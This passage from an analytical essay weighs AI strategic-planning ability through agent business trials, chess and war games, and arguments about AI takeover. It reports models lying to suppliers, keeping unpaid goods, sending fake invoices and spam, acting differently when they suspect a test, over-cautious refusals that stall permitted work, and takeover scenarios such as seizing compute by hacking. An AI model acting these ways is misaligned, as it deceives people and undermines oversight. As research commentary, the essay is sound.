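The arithmetic sets no maximum length for a plan. A tenfold reduction in uncorrected errors allows a plan about ten times as long, and developers have found several ways to reduce errors that much. Self-conditioning disappeared in reasoning models, and METR's time horizon grew from about an hour to about a week in less than two years. These results give little reason to believe that language models can't, in principle, carry out long plans.

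Ord notes that k stayed around 0.6 while models improved, so the 80% horizon remained a small fraction of the 50% horizon. Agents are becoming more reliable because the whole curve is moving towards longer tasks, but the way their success falls off with task length has not become more like people's.

Progress also seems slower where the work is messier. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations from METR's chart with data from OpenAI and Google on their internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI reported and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that between June and October 2026, OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolated ones. Part of the gap probably comes from comparing different tasks, since a company's own research depends on background knowledge that METR's tasks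 are designed not to require. But strategic work depends on such knowledge too, so the shorter horizons are probably the better guide to it.

The model's own limits, such as slips, forgetting and short-sighted choices, therefore look temporary. A more capable model can also find more ways to test a plan before acting on it. But it can't correct an error until something reveals it, and in strategy the first sign of a mistake is often a rival's response. That response may come months later, after the company has already sold the licence.

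## What happens when AI systems run businesses and open-ended projects

Having an AI agent run a business is the closest researchers can get to testing its strategic planning directly at little risk to anyone. The agent has to decide what to sell, spend money before it knows whether customers will come, and deal with suppliers who want to charge as much as they can. Profit is a clear measure of success, but it takes time to appear. Andon Labs, a company that puts AI agents in charge of simulated and real businesses, has run most of the best-known trials.

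### Selling snacks in a simulation

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave each model $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day to operate. The model searched for wholesalers and ordered stock by email, and another language model wrote the wholesalers' replies. A formula calculated each day's sales from the prices, the weather, the season and the variety on offer. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the model couldn't pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. The score was the model's net worth, including unsold stock.

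Every step was easy, and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of $2,218. The only person who tried the task had five hours and no preparation, and finished with $844. But the model's five runs varied widely, and in the worst it sold nothing. In the best, it tracked stock and average sales and worked out that it sold more at weekends, which the human player missed.

The worst run went wrong through a small mistake. Sonnet treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived, so its attempts to restock the machine failed. It concluded that the business had collapsed, announced its closure, and reported the $2 daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Other models made the same mistake. A person could have recovered by checking again later in the day, but the models rarely recovered, so one early mistake ruined months of trading.

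Running out of memory does not seem to explain why the models broke down. Each model had access to only the most recent 30,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of its history, though it could also save notes. Across nine models, Backlund and Petersson found a correlation of only 0.167 between the average day on which sales stopped and the average day on which memory became full. Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its memory was full, while Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped 86 days before its memory was full.

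This correlation is weak evidence because it comes from only nine models, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.75. In a separate, more convincing experiment, Backlund and Petersson gave a small model, GPT-4o mini, memories of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and it did worse with more memory. More memory alone would therefore not have prevented the breakdowns, whatever their cause.

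### Higher profits, with exceptions

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is harder. It simulates a full year and scores the agent only on its final bank balance. Some suppliers try to cheat the agent, and even the honest ones bargain. Deliveries arrive late, trusted suppliers go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The agent also gets better tools for notes and reminders. Epoch AI, which republishes the scores, describes the test as measuring reliability over a long period rather than single answers.

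The table shows average final balances for successive models. The last Fable score comes from a news report, and the others come from Andon Labs.

| Series | Earlier models | Latest model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT | GPT-5.5: $7,524; GPT-5.6 Sol: $9,619 | GPT-6 Sol: $14,428; GPT-6 Astra: $15,515 |
| xAI's Grok | Grok 4.3: $35; Grok 4.5: $3,887; Grok 4.6: $9,047 | Grok 4.7: $10,537 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus | Opus 4.6: $8,018; Opus 4.7: $10,937; Opus 5: $11,182 | Opus 5.5: $9,235 |
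| Anthropic's Claude Fable | Fable 5.1: $5,422 | Fable 5.2: $9,628 |

By September 2026, the record had been rising almost linearly, by about $822 a month. But Andon Labs fitted that trend only to models that had set a record, so it couldn't show newer models doing worse than older ones. Opus 5.5 made less than Opus 5, and Fable 5.1 made about half as much. Models also have plenty of room to improve, since the test's designers calculated that a good strategy could earn about $206 a day for 302 days, or more than $60,000.

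The best models kept using their tools at a steady rate all year and found cheap suppliers by bargaining persistently or looking elsewhere. Some also lied. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous one had charged those lower amounts. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that it had not paid for. Deception was not necessary for a high score, since GPT-6 Astra never lied and still made more than any of them.

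In another version of the test, several agents run machines at the same location and compete for customers. Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 played four of these games, and GPT-6 Sol won three. Its average balance was $10,530, about 27% less than it made alone. Opus 5.5 made 12% less than it did alone, and Grok 4.7 made 25% less. GPT-6 Sol, the best planner, also lost the most in dollars to competition, but it still finished well ahead.

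### First on an intelligence index and twelfth in business

In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the Intelligence Index, which combines results from many tests and is run by the independent tester Artificial Analysis. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, recommends the model for the hardest, longest and most complex tasks. He notes a large gain on the Remote Labor Index, a test based on freelance projects, and reports that the model solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

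Fable 5.2's result on Vending-Bench 2 was much less impressive. It came twelfth with $9,628, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first with $16,484, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

Andon Labs' September pages predate Fable 5.2, so they can't confirm its rank, but they are consistent with the report. The outlet's figure for GPT-6 Astra matches Andon Labs' to the cent. Only five models on the September pages made more than $9,628, so at least six of the eleven ahead of Fable 5.2 must have been added to the leaderboard later. Most of the leading models' scores have margins of error of more than $1,000, so Fable 5.2's exact rank means little, but its gap of almost $7,000 to the leader is harder to attribute to chance.

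Andon Labs offered several explanations for Fable 5.2's poor result, according to 新智元. The model identified the task as a test and even recalled details from the original paper, including that each product had a reference price and a base level of sales. It treated a supplier's closure as a possible trap and customers' complaints as test questions. Its orders were too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and it bargained weakly, paying 40% more for the same goods. It also had trouble keeping track of its affairs. Andon Labs said that reluctance to take risks explained only part of the result.

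Paying 40% more for stock can greatly reduce a shop's profit. If a drink costs $1 wholesale and sells for $2, the profit is $1. If the shop pays $1.40 instead, the profit falls to 60 cents, and it would have to sell two thirds more drinks to earn the same total.

Independent evidence suggests that Fable 5.2 behaves differently when it has reason to think it is being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave the model a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut. It took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence made little difference to Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

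cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that Anthropic found similar signs in Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released alongside Fable 5.2. In 43% of the audit transcripts, the model internally treated the situation as a test and this affected something it did. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema's complaint is that Anthropic doesn't say how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

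Fable 5.1 is evidence against the view that test recognition was the main cause. Its behaviour barely changed when peralice told it about the test, yet it made far less money than Fable 5.2. A model might ignore a hint about cheating and still distrust a simulated supplier, but something other than test recognition was probably holding the Fable models back before the newest one became so alert to tests.

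The explanations may be connected. An agent that suspects every supplier of being a trap has a reason to order little, and small orders weaken its bargaining position. The suspicion was partly justified, since some suppliers in the simulation cheat and others close. Andon Labs could separate the explanations by running the same model with and without the clues that reveal the simulation, then comparing its orders. If the model still ordered little and overpaid when it believed the business was real, its commercial judgement would be at fault.

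The index and the business test are too imprecise to show how closely general capability and strategic skill are related across models. The GPT and Grok series improved greatly at both over the year, which suggests that the two tend to rise together. But Fable 5.2 shows that the link is too weak to infer a particular model's business ability from its place on a general index.

### A software company with a million dollars

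*AutoVend* (2026) describes similar tests built around online shops and a supermarket. The test closest to strategic planning is probably *CEO-Bench*, by Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026). They criticise Vending-Bench because a language model playing a supplier may reward promises that no real supplier would believe. In their own simulation, fixed rules determine almost everything that happens.

The agent runs a fictional software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million and no customers. It sets prices, buys advertising, funds research and negotiates with large clients. It can't see how satisfied its customers are or how much they would pay, so it has to infer both from sales records and social media. Spending often comes weeks before the income it produces. A competitor also keeps raising customers' expectations.

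Chen and colleagues ran 16 models three times each. Only three of them finished even their best run with more than they started with:

| | Best final balance | Runs that ended in bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 |
| Simple program with fixed rules | $15.8 million | Not reported |

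The simple program, which used no language model, beat all the models. It kept prices fixed, concentrated on a few groups of customers and adjusted capacity to recent demand. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the reported version was the best of many tried in the simulation, which gave it something like practice. Each model had to learn the market while running the company. The result is therefore as much evidence that hands-on experience helps as it is that the models reason poorly.

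An earlier Fable model came first at running the software company, although its successors did poorly with vending machines. One likely reason is that the software task suits good programmers. Agents can search 19 database tables and write their own forecasting programs, and the strongest models did so. Fable 5 kept revising its plan until late in the run, while the weaker Opus 4.7 soon settled on cutting costs and waiting.

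Chen and colleagues also shortened the simulation to 50 days, and none of the models they tested finished with more than its starting balance. They conclude that most models are weak even at coordinating decisions towards a short-term goal. That may be true, but a company that has to spend before it earns may not recover its costs in 50 days, however good its manager is.

### An office shop and a café

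In mid-2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put a Claude model in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The experiment, Project Vend, tested whether an agent could manage stock, prices and orders by itself. IntuitionLabs reports that the shop lost money at first, partly because of a discount scheme. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found that, across its vending machines, the agents handled small tasks well but struggled with long-term planning and judgement, and often put pleasing customers ahead of making money. None had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in to help.

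A year later, Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that the machine at Anthropic was doing so well after six months that it was becoming "a bit boring", and that he doubted humans could do much better. This is the impression of someone whose company builds such systems, and he gave no comparison with a human shopkeeper. It is still a striking change from 2025. An office shop is also a good place to learn, because the same people buy similar things every week and complain quickly.

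A café is more difficult to run. Andon Labs signed a lease in Stockholm and gave an agent called Mona a budget and full authority over the business. In May 2026, after two weeks of trading, PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) gave a very favourable account. But ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* reports that the Gemini model behind the agent lost $6,000 before Andon Labs replaced it with a GPT model. A busy café can still lose money, so two weeks of strong sales were little evidence that the agent was managing it well.

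Andon Labs has also put an AI in charge of a shop in San Francisco. Petersson said its agents were now hiring staff, managing supply chains and passing government labour inspections. Agents that can do this have overcome many of the practical obstacles that might have kept them out of ordinary business, but the café showed that competent administration does not guarantee a profit.

### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

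On 30 November 2026, Andon Labs started a trial called Make Me a Million-Bench, or MMM-Bench. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each set up five real businesses, with $1,000 for each. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the rules. Every business had a bank account, a debit card, a website and email, but no human help. It could contact potential customers only if they had approached it first. It had to give refunds easily, deliver within 24 hours, and offer something that customers couldn't get by asking a chatbot.

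All 15 businesses lost money. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* gives the sales and losses of each one, which produce these totals and averages:

| Model | Total sales | Average loss per business | Range of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | $18 to $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | $95 to $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | $130 to $311 |

Astra sold nothing but came first because the ranking was by average profit and it spent the least. According to Faisal, it spent only $65 per business on advertising. It interpreted the 24-hour rule so strictly that it turned away customers who were ready to pay. It also refused to accept websites' terms of service on behalf of its businesses and asked for human help 21 times. All 15 businesses did worse than an agent that left all its money in the bank would have done.

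According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), Andon Labs said Astra had calculated that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy, but had based this conclusion more on pessimism than on data. That pessimism was correct for these 77 hours, since every competitor that tried to sell lost more. In a year-long contest, though, doing nothing would be a serious weakness, because a business that doesn't test the market can't find out when its pessimism is wrong.

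Fable 5.2's five businesses took in $698 and lost $1,013, so they must have spent about $1,711. On average, each sale brought in about $63 and cost about $156. The one with the most revenue, which printed funeral programmes at short notice, took in $338 from two sales but lost $503, more than any other business in the trial.

All 12 sales in the trial came through Google advertisements. Faisal reports that 1.7% of the people who clicked on Fable 5.2's advertisements bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, the same advertising would have produced

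$698 × 4 / 1.7 ≈ $1,642

This is about $70 less than Fable 5.2 spent across all five businesses, or $14 per business, if the additional orders had cost nothing to fulfil. So the model may have been fairly close to breaking even, as Andon Labs also concluded. The published losses would be larger if they included the cost of running the models.

The order of the first two models, Astra and Fable 5.2, could easily be chance, because their average losses differ by only $113 and losses varied widely from one business to another. Without the funeral programmes, Fable 5.2's average loss would have been $128. The $167 gap between Astra and Gemini 4 Neon is less likely to be luck, though it mainly shows that Astra was more reluctant to spend.

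### A strong plan and unnoticed mistakes

Fable 5.2's plan for Mollick was much more impressive than its results in MMM-Bench. Mollick wanted at least $20,000 a year for no more than 20 minutes of work a month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment salespeople which parks and water projects local governments were planning. It read public agendas from 201 cities and counties to produce the first issues, and it estimated the chance of success at 20% to 40%.

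Mollick stopped the trial before the launch, worried that the business would take customers' money and give them a poor product. The plan assumed that some necessary systems, which did not exist yet, would be easy to build. Mollick thought the business might be worth attempting with a few hours of human work a week. Models are extremely good at work like reading 201 sets of agendas, but the trial ended before the model had to persuade any salespeople to pay.

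Mollick also gave the model an open-ended project that didn't involve money. He asked it to create a fun version of the famously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Its first attempt, a website for a 15-week course with tests, was accurate but joyless. After Mollick complained, the model produced a childish game that involved ringing bells. It also explained the rhythm and wording of poems very confidently, without considering what Auden had said about them.

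The model fixed each problem in minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but it hadn't noticed any of them itself, even though it had used other agents to criticise every word and check the facts. Mollick isn't sure whether the cause was poor taste, a weakness of AI or an unclear request. If the request was unclear, a more sensible assistant might have asked what "fun" meant, or noticed that a website full of tests was unlikely to be fun.

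This weakness could be very costly in business. Mollick told the model exactly what was wrong, but a customer who finds a website boring just leaves. The owner sees only that nobody is buying, and has to work out whether the problem is the price, the product, the advertisement or the website. An agent that fixes faults quickly but rarely notices them will do well when an attentive manager points them out, but much worse when it works alone.

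### Comparing the agents with people

None of these trials compared the models with a matched group of people. The original Vending-Bench had one human player, and the 4% figure for advertisements comes from businesses that weren't part of MMM-Bench. Many people who started a business with $1,000 and had to sell something within 77 hours would probably lose money too. Andon Labs would have to give human founders the same money, rules and time to find out whether the models do worse than people.

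The rules also removed options that human founders normally have. MMM-Bench prohibited contacting potential customers directly, which is how many small businesses find their first customers. Its 24-hour delivery limit excluded most products that take time to make. The trial took place just before Christmas, which may have favoured some ideas, such as Fable 5.2's Santa business, over others. A company can reasonably lose money in its first three days if it is acquiring customers who will return, but the trial was too short to find out whether they would.

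Developers train their models to be careful, which makes the results harder to interpret. Fable 5.2 refused to enter a false date of birth on a sign-up form, while Gemini 4 Neon invented one twice. Astra refused to accept terms of service, so it could not use some websites. Such restraint can reduce profits without indicating poor strategic skill, and the same model might earn more if someone trained the restraint out of it.

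But agents with few scruples have done no better. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a trial in which seven models each got $300, a computer and instructions to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 for work it had never done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them so much spam that one complained publicly. None of the seven models earned any revenue. Most of them were not in MMM-Bench, so the comparison is rough, but the result still makes it hard to believe that caution alone explains the losses. The dishonest schemes were also easy to detect, which is a poor sign for any agent that would need to deceive people over a long period.

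Researchers can repeat a simulation many times, but models may recognise that it is a simulation. A real business has real customers, but researchers can't restart it to test another model from the first day. ZenML reports that Andon Labs has begun to combine the two approaches by copying a real business into a simulation at a chosen moment. Several models or people could then take over the same café on the same morning, although the customers from then on would be simulated.

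## What better planning is worth in an unpredictable and contested world

A business can fail because its manager planned badly, or because nobody could have known what customers and rivals would do. When events are that unpredictable, even a far better planner may gain little. The gain also depends on how strongly other people resist and the resources they start with.

### Twelve bounces

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023), an essay for the research group AI Impacts, uses a simplified pinball machine to show that some predictions are impossible for any intelligence. Three disks sit in a triangle on a flat, frictionless board, and the player wants the ball to bounce between them for as long as possible. The ball's path follows from simple geometry, so anyone who knew its starting position perfectly could predict every bounce.

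But no measurement is perfect. Suppose the ball is off to one side by a small distance. Because the disk is curved, the ball meets the surface at a slightly different angle, and the bounce doubles that difference. The error then grows as the ball travels to the next disk. If R is the radius of a disk and L is the distance between disks,

new error ≥ (2L / R) × old error

With R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm, each bounce multiplies the error by at least five. An uncertainty of 0.1 mm grows to 5 cm, more than the width of a disk, in about four bounces (ln 500 / ln 5 ≈ 3.9). A player measuring a million times more precisely, to about the width of an atom, could predict only about nine more bounces (ln 1,000,000 / ln 5 ≈ 8.6). Heninger puts the limit for any player at 12 bounces. Quantum mechanics rules out doing much better, because measuring the ball's position more precisely would make its speed less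 certain.

Predicting each extra bounce of a pinball requires five times the precision, so a vastly better forecaster can see only slightly further ahead. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* describes this as a task with a low ceiling. A superintelligence can't do much better than people at tic-tac-toe, which people already play almost perfectly, or at predicting pinball, which nobody can do well.

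### Steering instead of predicting

Good pinball players limit the ball's time among the disks instead of trying to predict 12 bounces. As Heninger acknowledges, they catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to them. One critic commenting on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* in a forum argued that this refutes the essay's claim about skill, since players can keep scoring without predicting the chaotic part of the board. Another commenter quoted a remark that professionals can go for days without losing a ball.

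Small changes in the ball's path grow with every bounce, which makes prediction hard but frequent correction powerful. If a player could nudge the ball after every bounce and bring the error back down to 0.1 mm, it would grow to only 0.5 mm before the next nudge, however long the game lasted. The player would need to predict only one bounce at a time. The critic gave the example of experimental fusion reactors, where fast but fairly simple control systems hold a chaotic plasma in place. Fast reactions or more powerful interventions can make up for poor predictions.

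A planner can also choose a plan that doesn't depend on the forecast. For example, a farmer who can't predict rainfall can build a reservoir. A commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* observed that people cope with the weather partly by finding ways to handle whatever happens.

These replies show that a limit on prediction doesn't itself limit what a planner can achieve. However, steering requires finding out about errors promptly and being able to correct them, and a strategist often can't do either. A rival, unlike a pinball, can also notice attempts to steer it and resist them. For an AI with a secret plan, every correction would also be another action that people might notice.

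The forum essay *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* adds that if chaos made good planning impossible, people couldn't plan well either. To argue that a superintelligence would do little better than we do, one would have to show that we have already found most of the world's predictable patterns. Nobody has shown this, and continued scientific progress suggests that it is false. But discoveries in physics are weak evidence that equally useful patterns remain to be found in politics.

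### An AI engineer or an AI chief executive

In a November 2022 essay, *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue that extra intelligence helps least with long-term strategy. They expect AI to surpass people in many fields, including programming and hacking. But the further ahead anyone tries to predict, the less a sophisticated forecast improves on a simple rule of thumb. Detailed weather simulations are very useful for the next few days, but for a day several months away they are hardly better than the seasonal average. Extra skill helps most at medium range, where a simple rule isn't good enough but the future isn't yet too chaotic to predict.

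Barak and Edelman imagine two competing companies. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other is run entirely by AI. An adviser can explain a proposal in terms that people can check, such as selling a product at a loss to gain market share. An AI chief executive might instead propose a strategy that it could justify only with an enormous tree of moves and countermoves, so its board would have to trust it blindly for years. Barak and Edelman doubt that such strategies would work well enough to give the all-AI company much of an advantage.

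The same comparison applies to an attempted takeover. An AI with long-term goals would face people with AI tools, which they could use to detect misinformation or write software with mathematically proven security. To win, it would have to outperform people and their tools combined. For this reason, Barak and Edelman recommend building powerful systems that have only short-term goals.

They also cite Swedish data in which doctors have higher intelligence scores than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. The comparison is weak support because companies and voters select leaders on several traits at once.

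One reader replied that Barak and Edelman would have to rule out every long-term strategy that gives the AI a large advantage, because the AI needs only one. Another objected to their treating science as short-term work. The mathematician Richard Hamilton, for example, outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes, long before Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof.

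Other critics pointed out that advantages can accumulate. The weather eventually loses all trace of small differences in its starting conditions, but a company that earns more this year can invest more next year. Even a small edge can become decisive in a long contest made up of many smaller ones. Suppose a planner has a 55% chance of winning each of a series of equally important, independent contests:

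| Number of contests | Chance of winning more than half |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 101 | 84% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% |

The result of any single contest would be little more predictable than a coin toss, but the better planner would almost certainly come out ahead over the thousand contests. In this case, skill is worth more over a longer horizon. That advantage cannot build up in a single irreversible gamble, such as an attempt to escape human control.

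An AI could also do without long plans. One critic suggested it would use its superior engineering skills to break into computer networks and take over their computing power, then decide what to do next. Barak and Edelman expect AI to become excellent at hacking, so their argument gives little reason to think such a plan would fail. Better defences might stop it, but that depends on people using their own AI tools well.

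Results since 2022 fit their forecast well. AI has advanced most in work that people can judge on its own merits, while agents still struggle to run companies. But we would expect the same pattern if training simply teaches checkable tasks more effectively, in which case the gap could close. The success of the fixed-rule program in *CEO-Bench* fits the view that simple rules do well over long horizons, but it also shows that the language models could have done much better, so chaos can't explain most of their losses.

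### Starting a rook down

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues in *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* that intelligence looks decisive only because we imagine contests in which everything else is equal. A superintelligent chess player with only a king and pawns would lose to an amateur with all the pieces. Hoel expects that great human players of the computer strategy game StarCraft would win consistently with a 30-second head start. He also claims that intelligence often matters less as games become more complex, because noise grows, information becomes scarcer, and numbers and resources count for more. An AI trying to conquer the world would start with almost nothing against all of humanity, and Hoel thinks it would have no way to win reliably.

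Chess is a good test of the claim about unequal starts, because a strong engine can start a game without one of its pieces. Volunteers have adapted Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, for such games. In 2025 it played several matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players. The table combines results from Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) and *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025), and Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025).

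| Leela starts without | Time for each human player | Opponents | Leela's wins, draws and losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Nakamura | 13, 2, 1 |
| A rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Nakamura | 7, 5, 2 |
| A rook | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | 39, 11, 9 |
| A rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 17 players with an average rating of about 2166 | 18, 8, 5 |

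Most strong players would once have considered a rook far too large a handicap. The players in the slow games included two international masters, the rank just below grandmaster, but no grandmasters. Leela played up to a dozen of them at once and moved at blitz speed. Everyone who beat it after starting a rook ahead played with at least 97% accuracy, as measured by another engine.

Hoel is still right that there is a limit. Nakamura drew a match of very fast games in which Leela had no queen. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports on blitz games in which Leela gave up its queen for only a knight. More than a dozen strong players, several of them grandmasters, tried to beat it over a long series, and only Jeffery Xiong succeeded, by 20 to 14.

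Time to think also makes a very large difference. Leela's organisers estimate that in slow chess it would be evenly matched with a player rated about 2400 if it started without a rook, and with one rated about 2600 if it started without a knight. In the rook games, its performance rating was about 600 points lower against players who had 90 minutes than against players who had three minutes. In an ordinary match, a 600-point advantage corresponds to an expected score of about 97%. People who discover a plot early enough to think carefully about their response should therefore be much harder to beat than people who have to react at once.

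Hoel's claim about complexity is weaker. Leela wins from behind in material by avoiding exchanges and keeping the board complicated until its opponent overlooks something. It avoids exchanges because, as Kaufman explains, having eight points' worth of pieces against nine is better than having four against five. Complexity helps the better planner here because that player can calculate the consequences. Complexity from chance events that neither player could foresee wouldn't help, and real strategy contains both kinds.

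The results also don't show that general chess ability is enough. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) attributes a tremendous improvement to a network specially trained for knight odds, and Kaufman reports that the specialised versions play far better from behind than normal engines. An AI facing humanity from a weak position might need similar practice against opponents who make human mistakes. If Nakamura had been allowed to consult Stockfish, which would have been closer to the contest Barak and Edelman have in mind, a one-rook lead would almost certainly have been enough for him to win.

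In the discussion of pinball, a commenter argued that no Go player, however intelligent, could beat an average person who started with enough extra stones. Another replied that people are giving AI systems as many stones as they can. A system that already controls bank accounts and company networks doesn't start from Hoel's position of having almost nothing.

### Allies, authority and copies

For Patel, the advantages that matter most are authority and trust. Games such as Go and Diplomacy isolate and reward strategic reasoning, which may lead us to overestimate how much power comes from clever schemes. Donald Trump is powerful because he has authority from a government that hundreds of millions of people consider legitimate. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but Britain had many people like him, and their inventions helped it build an empire.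 Patel cites work by the economist Garett Jones, who finds that intelligence and income are only modestly linked across individuals but strongly linked across nations.

Grace raises a similar doubt about whether intelligence is an overwhelming advantage. People are powerful largely because they share discoveries and build on them over generations, so an AI could be smarter than a person without being more powerful than humanity. Money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty also help people gain power, and an AI might lack them. Greater intelligence also doesn't automatically lead to control. Elephants, for example, are much cleverer than gnats but don't control them, although the example is limited because elephants have never tried.

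The best reply to Patel is the commenter's point that an AI could run as thousands of cooperating copies. Human organisations need leaders to get people with different skills and interests to work together, but copies could share skills and aims from the start. Another commenter expected AI systems to communicate with one another much more easily than with people. If power comes from cooperation, such easy cooperation could be a greater advantage than individual cunning.

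Copies of an AI could replace much of a company's staff, but the company would still need customers, a licence and the protection of the courts, all of which depend on people outside it. Copies also share weaknesses. If people discover that one has been lying, they have good reason to distrust all the others, whereas exposing a human conspirator casts less doubt on unrelated colleagues.

Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else by normal capitalist means, rather than a single AI to outthink everyone. People could see much of this happening but might not want to stop it. One of Hoel's readers suggested that humanity would hand over more and more decisions until it could no longer manage without AI. A system could gain power this way with only moderate strategic skill, because people would have done the hardest part for it.

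### Language models as diplomats

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate, form alliances and often betray one another. Meta's Cicero reached human-level play in 2022 by combining a language model with a separate planning program, after extensive training on human games. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) reports that a later analysis attributed Cicero's success mainly to its strategy rather than its communication. Cicero is therefore better evidence that AI can learn to plan against people in a particular game than that it can persuade them.

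General-purpose language models struggled even to follow the rules. *SPIN-Bench* (March 2025) reports that only three of the models it tested could finish a minimal version of the game. By August, Duffy and colleagues had gotten small models to complete full games without special training, largely by describing the board and the legal moves more clearly.

Each model then played France in 20 games against six opponents that all ran on the same small model. The models' scores had a correlation of 0.65 with their ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers. Better general-purpose models therefore tended to be better at Diplomacy, as we would expect if intelligence brings planning skill. But there were only a few models, and their opponents were weak.

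Instructions also made a large difference. Unless told to attack, the models often kept their armies where they were. When Duffy and colleagues told one small model to attack and gave it more examples of useful orders, it won nine games out of ten instead of three. Since the model itself was the same, some of its earlier failures must have come from excessive caution.

OpenAI's o3 scored 3.1 points more than Kimi-K2, a Chinese model, when players couldn't negotiate, but only 0.65 more when they could, and that smaller lead might easily have been chance. Duffy and colleagues suspect that o3's good relations with other players made it less likely to take territory from them.

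In a separate test, a model played Turkey, which every other player considered an enemy, and had one round of negotiation to improve relations. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. But the same small model, Mistral-Small, controlled every player Turkey had to persuade, so the result may not apply to other models, let alone to people.

### Language models in nuclear crises

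In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's next action, and then chose a public signal and a private action at the same time. The signal didn't have to match the action, so a model could promise restraint while preparing an attack. Options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and accidents sometimes made an action more aggressive than the model had intended.

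The models reasoned about what their opponents believed and tried to deceive them without any instruction to do so. They could clearly do more than follow a fixed plan. But their success depended heavily on the scenario:

| | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 8 of 12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 12 |

These figures leave out the three games in which a model played against a copy of itself. GPT-5.2 was passive in open-ended crises but became calculating and aggressive when a deadline threatened it with defeat. There were too few games for the exact win rates to mean much, and the scenarios differed in more than their deadlines. Still, anyone who had seen only one kind of crisis would have badly misjudged both models.

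No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, even when it was losing badly. At most, models reduced the level of violence. Threats more often led to counter-escalation than to compliance. Never making concessions is a serious weakness in a strategist, because it rules out any settlement that requires one. Winning the game also isn't necessarily good for the country, since the winner can still suffer terrible losses.

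All the players were AI systems, so Payne's results don't show how the models would do against human leaders. Payne cites a 2024 study that compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and took little account of differences between opponents. Those models are now old, but Payne's much newer ones were also quick to escalate.

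Even the language a prompt is written in may affect a model's choice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) put nine models in the same fictional crisis and changed only the language of the prompt. Only one of the two countries had nuclear weapons, and the game's rules were designed to make launching them the best move. The rest of the title recommends asking in Japanese, which implies that the language can make a model less likely to launch. A model that doesn't launch may be following its safety training rather than planning badly, but its strategic judgement is hard to rely on if translating the prompt can change it.

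## How human-like and non-human models of AI answer the question

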